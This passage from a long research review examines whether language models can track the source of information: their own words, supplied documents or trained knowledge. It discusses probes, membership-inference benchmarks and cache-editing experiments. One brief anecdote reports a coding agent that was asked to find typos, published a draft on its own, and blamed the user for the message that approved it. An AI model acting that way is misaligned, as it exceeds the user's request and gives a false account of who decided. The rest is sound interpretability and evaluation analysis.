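The real models came close to this. Without feedback, they answered "external" for 76.3 percent of supplied words and 61.5 percent of their own, or 69 percent of all words. A model that answered "external" at that rate regardless of the source would be right about 69 percent of supplied words and 31 percent of its own. The actual accuracies were each about 7 points higher, which is the only sign in the averages that the models could tell the sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues report that *d′* was near zero for most models without feedback. Llama 3.3 was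 the exception, with 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. At the other extreme, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with the extra training judged all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations.

When a test has equal numbers of supplied words and the model's own words, accuracy on supplied words minus accuracy on the model's own words is 2*b* − 1, where *b* is the share of all answers that are "external". The gap alone is therefore not evidence that supplied words are easier to attribute. Supplied words might have richer features that make "external" the natural answer, but a habit of answering "external" would produce the same gap. Researchers could test for a habit by asking about first words that appeared in no pair. If a model also answered "external" 70 percent of the time for those words, it would be answering from habit rather than memory.

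### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

Ranjan and colleagues also examined whether models were more confident when they were right, and in Experiment 2 they mostly weren't. Within the same conversation, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct.

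Their most striking example is Llama 3.3 with 10 pairs. Feedback raised its *d′* from 2.01 to 2.28, but the Type 2 AUC of its confidence fell to 0.34. The Type 2 AUC is the share of all pairings of a right answer with a wrong one in which the right answer had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and at 0.34 the wrong answers tended to have the higher confidence.

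This does not necessarily mean that Llama 3.3 misjudged its own reliability. Suppose it gets all five of its own words right with a confidence of 4, four supplied words right with a confidence of 6, and one supplied word wrong with a confidence of 5. Its confidence follows accuracy perfectly among the supplied words. But only four of the nine right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one, so the AUC is 4/9, or 0.44. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the low value reflects a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word, and that for supplied words alone, Llama 3.3's confidence followed accuracy better with feedback than without. The AUC is also undefined for conversations without mistakes, so 0.34 describes only conversations with at least one. Someone who used the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would still be misled in those conversations.

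### Feedback and reversed answers

With feedback and 10 pairs, the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma had a *d′* of −0.95. A model would get this score if it labeled about a third of its own words and about two thirds of the user's words "internal". Guessing gives a *d′* near zero, so the model must have had some information about the sources but matched it to the wrong answers. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of responses, not a loss of discrimination.

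The feedback complicates the comparison because it put written source labels into the transcript, which a model could later look up. After a supplied word, the feedback message labeled the last trial "a perceived trial type". Each label came at the start of the next trial's message, right beside a different word pair. A model that attached each label to the wrong pair would make systematic mistakes, but with five pairs of each kind in random order, this would produce a *d′* of only about −0.28, which could explain at most part of Gemma's reversal.

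Copying failures were also more common with feedback, and at the smaller set size their odds were 3.7 times higher. Feedback both added corrections and lengthened the conversations, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the increase.

### Whether the models still had the early turns

The models may not always have had the whole conversation. Ranjan and colleagues ran them with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and left the context length at its default. An older version of Ollama's FAQ lists that default as 2,048 tokens, while later documentation lists about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000, depending on the graphics processor's memory. Their methods description doesn't specify the version of Ollama or the amount of memory.

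According to *Silent Truncation*, a page from FAUN.dev's independent course on Ollama, the software drops the oldest messages without an error when a conversation is too long, keeping the system's instructions where it can. Judging roughly from the published prompts, 10 pairs and their test questions would take about 1,000 tokens without feedback, and 20 pairs would take about 6,000 with feedback, not counting the instructions. The longest conversations would therefore have exceeded the smaller default context limits but fitted easily into the larger ones.

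We don't know whether any turns were lost. Llama 3.3's high scores suggest that it usually had the pairs it needed, but a smaller model on a processor with less memory could have had a shorter context. If so, hardware might explain part of the difference in scores between models. Repeating the experiment with a fixed context long enough to hold the whole conversation would settle this. In the existing data, unusually poor accuracy on the earliest pairs would suggest that turns were lost, though models can also do poorly on early text that is still in the context.

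### Whether active parameters matter

Llama 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token. It performed more like the Gemma models than like Llama 3.3. Ranjan and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of active parameters, rather than the total number, matters for source attribution.

One mixture-of-experts model is not enough to establish this. Llama 4 also differs from the other models in its training data and later tuning, either of which could explain its score. The researchers say the idea needs testing on more models of this type.

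In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 25 open-weight models recognised messages in their own role. Performance had practically no correlation with active parameters (0.09) and a moderate one with total parameters (0.42). This is some evidence against a general rule that active parameters determine how well a model tracks sources, but it does not refute the claim about word pairs, because the task is different.

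### What role labels can and cannot tell a model

In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, the model writes the second word in every trial, whether it invents the word or copies it, so the role label on its reply is the same in both cases. To identify the source, the model has to check whether the user's turn contained a word or a blank. The task therefore tests whether the model can find and use an earlier part of the record, which is quite different from a person judging a memory without one. A wrong answer does not show whether the model failed to find the right turn, misread it, or read it correctly but gave the wrong label.

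Li and colleagues tested whether a model uses the role assigned in a conversation to identify its own messages. They put the same short text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system, and asked the model who had written it. The model had not necessarily generated the text, even when it appeared in an assistant message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others.

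Only 7 of the 25 models passed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77 percent for its own messages and at most 7 percent for other messages. Some of the other models that passed had much weaker results. In one set of runs, LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B attributed to itself 24 percent of its own messages and 5 percent of the user's. Most of these conversations opened with the message being tested, which is unusual for an assistant's message. When the researchers put a user's request before it, 5 of 17 models passed.

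The researchers then looked for a difference in the models' hidden states. They measured the distances between the states for the assistant's version of a text (A), the user's (U) and the system's (S), and calculated

*R* = distance(U, S) / average of distance(A, U) and distance(A, S)

A small *R* means that the assistant's version is far from the other two, which are close together. By a criterion based on this ratio, 13 models marked their own messages, including all 7 that recognised them. The other 6 had the mark but did not use it to answer the question.

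Li and colleagues tested whether the mark affected the answers by editing it in six of the models that had passed. They replaced a small part of the hidden states for the model's own message with the corresponding part from the user's version. The models then answered "you" at most 7 percent of the time. They could still report the last number in the message and do an unrelated multiplication, so the edit had not simply damaged them.

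The model could sometimes behave correctly without the mark. In a guessing game where the model's role depended on who had written an earlier message, Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning still played the right role in every game after the researchers removed the mark from its own message. Formatting also mattered, since the probability of "you" fell from 79 to 10 percent when they left out an empty reasoning block that the chat software normally adds to this model's messages. So a model won't necessarily use a role label in the transcript.

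### Tests on more recent models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They inserted or replaced text in the assistant's turns and asked the models whether the text was their own. The role label wrongly marked this text as the model's, so the model had to notice that something else about it didn't fit.

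Several models did better than chance, but their success depended on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on transcripts of programming tasks and close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Writing style, leftover formatting and whether a task had succeeded all affected the answers. Models that simply continued a conversation almost never remarked on the inserted text. These results show that some recent models can pick up clues to authorship, but they don't show that the models keep a reliable record of what they wrote.

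Some tests leave out the conversation. The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) measures whether a model can identify its own text from regularities in the writing, without remembering writing it. That ability would do little to help the café agent, because a delivery date it guessed looks just like one from the supplier.

Neither approach repeats the word-pair experiment on current models. The poor results after a delay therefore apply to the six models that Ranjan and colleagues tested, and newer ones may do much better.

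### Altered attributions in real conversations

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes errors that enter a conversation when a model restates something from earlier in it. Bensen, an independent researcher, took two examples from his own work with language models. In one, he and a model had written a document together, and he asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model replied that "you've been sneaking" theoretical content into it, which attributed their joint work to him alone.

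In the other example, a user said that he would come back to a software framework and unify it later, but first needed to get out of an immediate problem. The model's plan included "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen interprets this as turning a postponed commitment into a prohibition. The phrase could also mean that they should stop discussing unification for the day, so the error is less clear-cut than he suggests.

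Bensen showed this second exchange to models from 10 families in 40 scripted sessions. At first, the models noted that something had gone wrong in 16 sessions but did not identify the reversal in any. After further questions, they found the relevant passages without being pointed to them in 11 sessions and with explicit prompting in 21. In the other 8, they had not fully identified the passages when the questioning ended.

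This is weak evidence about how common such errors are. All 40 sessions used one exchange, Bensen alone judged the answers, and he changed the wording of the questions during the testing. The models were also commenting on someone else's conversation, not tracking their own. He did not test the example about authorship on other models. His cases are more useful as examples of an error to look for, especially since a mistaken restatement can be copied into a summary and remain there after the original turn is gone.

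The software surrounding the model also matters. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to find typos in a draft. The agent found five, produced a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When he asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argues that such errors are distinct from hallucinations and from problems caused by giving an agent too many permissions.

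The anecdote doesn't establish whether the software or the model made the error. If the software had labelled the agent's message as the user's, the model could have read the label correctly and still named the wrong author. If the label was right, the model misused it. Determining which happened would require the exact text sent to the model, including the role labels, which a screenshot of the chat does not show.

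## Detecting whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's weights

The assistant that made the Moon poster would have written 3,475 kilometres whether it took the figure from the NASA fact sheet or from its weights, so the answer is not evidence of either source.

Whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's weights may matter only once the text changes. Suppose an airline's chatbot has the refund policy in its context window. As long as the policy matches what the model learned in training, customers get the right answer from either source. If the airline then changes the policy, a chatbot that has been relying on its weights may go on giving the old rule. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that checking the output against the document won't reveal this problem in advance, because the output is consistent with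 the document whichever source the model used.

A model's weights often give the same answer as the supplied document. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) asked three models questions without the documents and then checked whether their answers conflicted with the documents. The share of conflicts ranged from 14 to 82 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions. The largest model had the fewest conflicts on every set. It is hardest to tell where an answer came from when there is no conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) calls this case "trivial", which is reasonable if the aim is to get the right answer.

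### Why researchers began with conflicts

Earlier studies got around the problem by making the document and the weights disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name or number and checked which of the two the model gave. They summarised the results with a memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

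Here *p*ₒ is the number of questions for which the model gave the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the number for which it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original 30 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times, *M* is 30/80, or 37.5 percent.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet and colleagues gave a model prompts that each contained a statement contradicting what it had learned, followed by a question on the same subject. They labelled an answer contextual if it followed the statement and parametric if it matched what the model had learned. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's hidden states.

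The labels are fairly convincing, since a model that repeats an invented name almost certainly got it from the prompt. But when the prompt conflicts with the weights, the model's choice between the two answers depends on more than which sources it has. Longpre and colleagues found that when they replaced a number with text, the model gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its training data. A passage that gives "Portugal" as the year a war ended is easy to reject. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models relied less on their weights when the retrieved passages were more likely to contain the answer. The ratio can also be low because the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out.

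A probe trained on conflicts might therefore learn to detect that the model has rejected the passage. When the passage and the weights agree, the model has nothing to reject, so the probe might find no signal.

Conflicts between the supplied text and the model's weights are still worth studying for their own sake. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, identified the facts a model lacked for a multi-step problem and then supplied the correct ones. This helped surprisingly little and sometimes made performance worse. Some models failed to take in the new facts, and some took them in but reasoned badly, so a model can draw on the right source and still get the answer wrong.

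### AttriWiki

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe without using conflicts. Their method, AttriWiki, builds examples in which only one source can supply the answer. They applied it to three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in five steps:

1. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three named entities from each, such as people or places, leaving out numbers and dates.
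2. They tested whether the model could name each entity without having read the passage. For King Henry III, one test was to ask who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. Another was a dialogue in which Alice can't remember the name and Bob supplies it. If the model got the name in any of three tests, the entity counted as known.
3. If the entity was known, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it was unknown, they left it in and deleted a different entity, so that a deletion would not give away the type of example.
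4. They added an unfinished sentence such as "The king is called ..." and let the model complete it.
5. They recorded the hidden states at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the entity's name, and trained probes to tell the two types of example apart.

The second step is deliberately lenient in counting entities as known, because Brink and colleagues would rather discard a usable example than count an entity as unknown when the model could recall it.

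Their main probe blends the hidden states from all the layers and then makes a single yes-or-no prediction:

**h̄** = α₁**h**₁ + α₂**h**₂ + ... + α_L **h**_L

*p* = σ(**w** · **h̄** + *b*)

**h**₁ is the hidden state at the first layer, **h**₂ at the second, and so on. The α values are positive, add up to 1, and determine how much each layer counts. To ensure this, the probe learns a number θ for each layer and sets that layer's α to e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all layers. The product **w** · **h̄** multiplies each entry of the blended vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns this total into the probability that the answer came from the model's weights. A total of 2 gives 88 percent, and a total of −2 gives 12 percent.

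Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class that the probe finds. On articles that the probe had not seen in training, the blended probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A probe on the final layer alone scored lower, at 0.84 to 0.90. A small neural network did only slightly better than the blended probe, with a top score of 0.96.

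Some of this success could come from the wording of the passages, because the facts a model knows tend to appear in different kinds of text from the facts it doesn't. To check, the researchers trained classifiers on the passages alone. These scored about 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Passages with unknown entities had more phrases like "born in", and those with known entities had more words about countries and nationalities. The wording therefore explains some, but not most, of the probe's performance.

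### Source or repetition?

The probe might only be detecting that the model is writing a name that has already appeared. The classifiers trained on the passages can't rule this out, because they weren't given the answer. In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the passage when the example is contextual and is missing when it is parametric, so a program that searched the passage for the model's answer would sort most of the examples correctly without using any hidden states.

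Brink and colleagues ran several further tests using questions from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a paragraph containing the answer, and WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs.

| What the model had | Where the answer should come from | Result for the blended probe |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph with the answer, which the model could not give without it | The paragraph | 92 to 99.6% correct |
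| A question with no paragraph | The weights | 95.5 to 99.6% correct |
| A known fact and an unrelated paragraph | The weights | 92% classified as coming from the weights |
| An unrelated paragraph that happens to contain the answer's words | The weights | 72% correct |
| A known fact and a paragraph that also gives it | Either | 87% classified as coming from the paragraph |

A probe that only detected whether a paragraph was present would also do well on the first two tests, but the third result rules out that explanation. The fourth tests directly whether the probe relies on repeated words, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72 percent. That is well above chance, so the probe detects something besides repetition, but repetition evidently causes some of its errors. The small neural network fell to 54 percent, close to chance. Brink and colleagues didn't verify that the paragraphs in this test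 were irrelevant, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct classifications.

The last row corresponds to the Moon poster example. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the paragraph when both sources are available. This conclusion assumes that the probe is accurate on these examples, which nobody can check because nobody knows which source the model used. A detector of repetition would also have classified most of these answers as coming from the paragraph. Brink and colleagues also argue that the result shows the probe isn't merely detecting whether the model knows the fact. That argument is sound, since the model knew the fact in every one of these examples.

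When a model answers 3,475 and that figure is in the supplied fact sheet, it isn't obvious how to establish where the answer came from. Changing the figure in the fact sheet would create a conflict, and the model may behave differently in a conflict. Deleting the figure would force the model to use its weights. The answer might also have come from both sources at once. Brink and colleagues cite a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that the two kinds of knowledge travel through largely separate parts of a model and exist side by side. If either source would have been enough to produce 3,475, removing one would not change the answer, and there may be no single source to identify.

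The probe also worked on conflicts, although its training data contained none. It scored 0.77 to 0.81 on the kind of prompts that Tighidet and colleagues used, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for their own probe. This supports the view that the two situations share a signal. But the scores were well below those on AttriWiki and varied by subject. For Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.84 on geography and 0.37 on companies and their products, which hardly appear in AttriWiki.

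#### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also tested whether answers are wrong more often when a model relies on the wrong source. When the fact was in the model's weights but the supplied paragraph was irrelevant, relying on the paragraph raised the error rate by up to about 70 percent. When the fact was not in the weights but the paragraph contained it, relying on the weights raised the error rate by about 30 percent. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20 percent would rise to as much as about 34 percent in the first case and to about 26 percent in the second.

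This is partly unsurprising, because a name copied from an irrelevant paragraph will usually be wrong. The comparison also relies on the probe to identify the model's source, and a hard question could cause the model to both use the wrong source and give a wrong answer. Many answers were wrong even though the source was right, so the probe can't replace checking the answer.

A probe would at least add little expense or computation. Preparing the data for another model required $2.33 in fees and up to about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the finished probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. However, each model needs its own probe, and someone who can only use a model through a company's website can't read its hidden states.

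### Comparing the model with and without the document

Yu and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Computational Reality Monitoring after the psychological theory. They run the model twice, once with the document and once without it, and measure how far the document moves the hidden states. At each layer ℓ they calculate

LTSℓ = (**h**ℓ with document − **h**ℓ without document) · **v**ℓ

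LTS stands for "latent trajectory shift". The unit vector **v**ℓ points in the direction along which these differences in the hidden state vary most from one document to the next. For example, take a hidden state with two entries instead of the usual thousands, and let **v** be (0.8, 0.6). If the document moves the hidden state by (3, 1), the score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. If the document moves it by (−3, 4), the score is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 0, even though the movement is larger, because it is at right angles to **v**. Each document gets one score per layer, for 10 to 23 layers. A simple classifier makes a prediction from these scores and a few measures of the output, though the output measures contribute almost nothing.

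The classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues used 250 passages from WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia text divided into "members", which the model supposedly trained on, and "non-members", which it supposedly did not. They measured success by AUC, which here is the share of pairs of a member and a non-member in which the member scores higher. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text reached 0.55 to 0.60.

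They also tried choosing **v**ℓ using the labels, which raised the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.98 for three models. Those scores should be treated with more caution, because they used 100 of the 250 passages both to set the direction and to evaluate it.

#### Membership as a stand-in for source

Yu and colleagues' method detects whether the document was in the training data. They use this as a proxy because a model can recall a document only if it has trained on it, but they say explicitly that the method doesn't show which source produced a given answer.

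The proxy can fail in both directions. A model may have trained on the NASA fact sheet and still read the figure from the copy in front of it. Or it may recall 3,475 from other pages even though the fact sheet is newer than the model. Membership is also a single label for the whole document, so if the teacher asks two questions about the fact sheet and the assistant answers one by reading and the other from memory, the label will be wrong for one of them.

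AttriWiki's labels are better in this respect because Brink and colleagues made only one source available for each answer. Yu and colleagues say that experiments with enforced sources are one of the steps still needed to go from establishing membership to identifying the source.

### What the failure on MIMIR means

It is also uncertain whether the method detects membership. On another benchmark, MIMIR, it performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues think this is because the method needs members and non-members of a similar kind, which they believe MIMIR doesn't provide. They describe its members as documents from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and its non-members as Wikipedia and patent documents.

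This doesn't match *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced MIMIR. It describes drawing members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, separately for each type of text, so Wikipedia articles are compared with other Wikipedia articles. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) adds that the documents were in random order before the split, which avoids a large difference between the groups. If the groups had come from different collections, the method's failure would be hard to explain, since Wikipedia articles and patents should be easy to tell apart.

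The method may instead succeed on WikiMIA because the members and non-members differ in date. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced WikiMIA, the non-members describe events after a model's training. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples, including an article on the Academy Awards ceremony of 12 March 2023. A reader can tell that this text is recent without knowing anything about the model.

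In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier on which words appear in WikiMIA's passages, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. The best published method that used a model identified 43.2 percent of the members, and looking for dates in the text identified 52.3 percent.

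Yu and colleagues ran controls, but none of them removes the date gap. In the most relevant one, they replaced the non-members with others on topics closer to the members', and the AUC changed by at most 0.06 in the three models they tested. This control does test whether the method merely detects topics, since it cut the AUC for Mistral-7B from 0.93 to 0.58 when they used the length of the movement instead of its direction. But it doesn't remove differences in date, because articles on the 2016 and 2023 Academy Awards have the same topic. The method also succeeded on BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, but that result has a similar weakness. BookMIA's non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later, and Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 there from the words alone.

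WikiMIA's labels may also be wrong for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Das and colleagues date its members to before 2017 and its non-members to after January 2023, and note that it suits models trained between those dates. Both model families came out in 2024 and may well have trained on Wikipedia pages from 2023. Yu and colleagues date the non-members to after February 2018, which would make it even more likely that the models had trained on them. If the models had seen both groups, the dates would be the main difference left between them, which might also explain why the methods based on probability did so poorly.

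The same problem weakens MIMIR as evidence against the method. Its labels are correct for models trained on the Pile, such as the Pythia family that Duan and colleagues tested. But a Llama or Qwen model could have trained on Wikipedia articles from both halves, in which case even a perfect membership detector would score 0.5. The method's failure on MIMIR is therefore consistent with the rival explanation but doesn't prove it. There is still no result in which the method detects membership without a date gap.

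*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get comparable sets of documents that a model has and hasn't been trained on. Partway through training, a model has been trained on the earlier documents but not the later ones. If the developers shuffled the documents first, the two groups differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues made such a split for the Pythia models, and classifiers given only the text scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published methods for detecting membership also did no better than chance. The split requires public training data in a known order, which Llama and Qwen models don't have, but Yu and colleagues' method could be run on Pythia. A score well above 0.5 there would be much stronger evidence than any result on WikiMIA.

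### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Even if a probe passed all these tests, the model might not use the source information the probe detects, just as some models in Li and colleagues' experiments didn't use the internal mark on their own messages.

Yu and colleagues did interfere with the hidden states. When they replaced the final token's state with the one from the run without the document, the AUC changed by less than 0.01. When they added random noise to whole blocks of layers, it fell by 0.001 to 0.41, depending on the model, the layers and the amount of noise. They regard the second result as causal evidence that these layers help to preserve the information. But both experiments measured how well the classifier could still separate the two groups of documents, so they show which layers the classifier depends on. Neither measured whether the model's answers changed.

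To test whether a model uses information about the source of its answer, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. For example, they could give the model a passage that contradicts the answer in its weights, push its hidden states in the direction that AttriWiki's probe associates with answering from supplied text, and see whether it switches to the passage's answer. This experiment would not show whether the model can report its source when asked.

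An outside monitor can use the information even if the model doesn't. The airline could run a probe alongside its chatbot and send an answer to staff whenever the probe indicated that the refund rule came from the weights. The probe would have to be right when the policy page and the weights agree, and researchers don't yet have ground-truth labels for that case.

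## What a model draws on when asked for its source

The teacher with the Moon poster could ask the assistant whether it took 3,475 kilometres from the fact sheet or already knew the figure. The reply would be a source report, which is a model's statement of where its answer came from. Anyone can ask for one without a probe or access to hidden states. Its reliability depends partly on what information the model uses to produce it.

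Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open-weight models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document in the context window. They then asked for the source of the answer and allowed two replies, "context" for the document and "knowledge" for what the model already knew. They considered three explanations of how a model chooses between them:

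- Re-reading: the model looks at the document again.
- Judging: the model compares its answer with what it knows.
- Reading a trace: while the model was answering, it left information about the source in its key-value cache, and it now consults that information.

The researchers told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their knowledge. With the question "What is the capital of France?", a typical set of runs looks like this:

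| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

These reports are evidence that judging is not the whole explanation. The model answers "Paris" three times with the same knowledge of France, yet it reports "context" once and "knowledge" twice. Re-reading would explain all four reports, because the document states the answer only in the first two runs. A trace would also explain them. To tell re-reading from a trace, the researchers had to change the document after the model had answered.

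### Changing the document after the answer

After a model has read the sentence about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", its cache holds keys and values for the document, the question and the answer. The keys affect how much a later token draws on each earlier token, and the values carry the information it draws. The model computed the entries for the question and answer while it could attend to the document, so they may contain information from it.

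After the answer was complete, Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with the entries for an unrelated sentence such as the one about Canada. They left the rest of the cache unchanged and then asked about the source. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the replacement fitted exactly.

A model that re-read the document would now have to report "knowledge", since nothing in the document mentions Tokyo, but the edits changed 0 percent of the four models' reports. The reverse edit had no effect either. After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, the researchers inserted the sentence giving Paris as the capital, and the model still reported "knowledge". The models quoted the new documents correctly when asked, so they could read them.

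So re-reading can't be the whole explanation in this setting, and neither can re-reading combined with judging, because both depend on the document now in view. The original document may still have contributed to the answer, since it was present when the model processed the question. The researchers repeated the test with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences and got nearly the same result. After they deleted or replaced a paragraph containing a false answer, the models still reported "context" at least 98.4 percent of the time.

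### Transplanting the question and answer

To test for a trace, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs in which the model had answered "Paris" to the same question but had been given different documents. In one pair, for example, one document contained the true sentence about France and the other contained the sentence about snow. The researchers copied the cache entries for the question and answer from the France run into the snow run. The snow run's text, including its document, stayed the same, but the model now reported "context". When they copied the entries the other way, the model reported "knowledge" even though its document contained the true sentence.

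This happened with every eligible report in all four models. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports matched the run that supplied the entries. Someone reading only the transcripts would have no reason to change their verdict after a transplant, so the models must have used something that the words alone do not show.

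Much of this information was in the entries for the question. In three of the models, transplanting those entries alone changed 75 to 100 percent of reports, while transplanting the answer's entries alone changed at most 3 percent. The larger OLMo model was less regular in one direction, where the question's entries changed 30 percent of its reports and the answer's entries changed none, but both together changed all of them. A model computes the question's entries before it writes any of the answer. They may reflect the presence of a useful document, or the answer the model is about to give, but they can't be a record of how it wrote the answer.

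### Steering the report along one direction

The researchers next looked for the part of the cache that made the difference. In the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, they compared the values in runs where the document supported the answer with those in runs where it was irrelevant:

**d**(ℓ, *s*) = mean over *i* of [**V̄**(ℓ, *s*, *i*, supporting) − **V̄**(ℓ, *s*, *i*, irrelevant)]

**V′**(ℓ, *t*) = **V**(ℓ, *t*) ± α **d**(ℓ, *s*)

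ℓ is a layer of the model, *s* is either the question or the answer, and *i* is one of the facts used for the comparison. **V̄** is the average of the value vectors over all the tokens in *s*, and **d** is the average difference that a supporting document makes to it. The second line changes the value vector **V** of a token *t* in *s* to **V′**. Adding **d** moves the vector toward the state the model is in when a document supports the answer, and subtracting **d** moves it away. α sets the size of the change, which equals the average difference when α = 1.

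For example, take value vectors with two entries instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. If the averages are (3, 1) with a supporting document and (1, 0) with an irrelevant one, **d** is (2, 1). At α = 2, adding α**d** to a token's value vector of (1, 1) gives (5, 3).

Afendulev and colleagues calculated **d** from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested it on others, such as painters and inventors. They changed the values after the model answered but before asking it about the source. The table gives the percentage of reports that changed, with OLMo first and Qwen second.

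| Document | Change in the report | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | knowledge to context | 42.6 / 4.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neutral sentence | knowledge to context | 12.8 / 0 | 88.5 / 2.4 | 100 / 100 |
| False answer | context to knowledge | 0 / 12.5 | 60.5 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| True answer | context to knowledge | 0 / 0 | 46.6 / 96.6 | 98.9 / 100 |

At α = 3, the push reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. The models could still repeat their answers and quote the document in the two conditions the researchers checked, which were irrelevant facts at α = 2 and false answers at α = 3.

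The push did little at α = 1, so the larger pushes may have forced the models into states they would never reach on their own. A further test addresses much of this concern because it used only differences that occur naturally between runs. The researchers repeated the transplant but restored the recipient's original component along the fitted directions, for both keys and values. The share of reports that changed fell from 100 percent to 1.1 percent in OLMo and 0 in Qwen. When they instead copied only that component from the donor, 97.9 percent of reports changed in OLMo and 100 percent in Qwen. Restoring other components that accounted for a similar share of the difference between runs prevented almost none of the changes.

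Pushing along the same value directions also changed the models' answers. When the prompt included a document that gave Tokyo as the capital and an instruction to follow it, pushing away from the document while the model was answering switched 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's to the remembered one. When the instruction was to distrust the document, the opposite push switched 85 percent of OLMo's answers and 73 percent of Qwen's to the document's answer. Random pushes switched at most 4.1 percent of answers, except in the test of pushing OLMo toward the document, where they switched 24 percent. Changing information about the source therefore changes what the model does, which a probe alone can't show.

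### Whether the trace records a document's presence or its use

The supporting documents contain the answer and the irrelevant ones don't, but the two kinds probably also differ in whether the model uses them. Afendulev and colleagues say that their main comparison can't separate these two differences. When the document gives Paris as the capital, the model reports "context", but the answer was also in its weights and could have come from there, as in the Moon poster example.

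In a second comparison, they kept the same false document and changed only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. To remove the effect of the instruction itself, they subtracted the difference it made with an irrelevant document. Pushing the answer's values along the resulting direction at α = 3 changed the reported source from "context" to "knowledge" in all of Qwen's runs with false documents and 72 percent of OLMo's. The document was available in both runs, so this direction may be closer to a record of whether the model used it. But the direction could also reflect whether the answer matches the document, and the researchers leave the question open.

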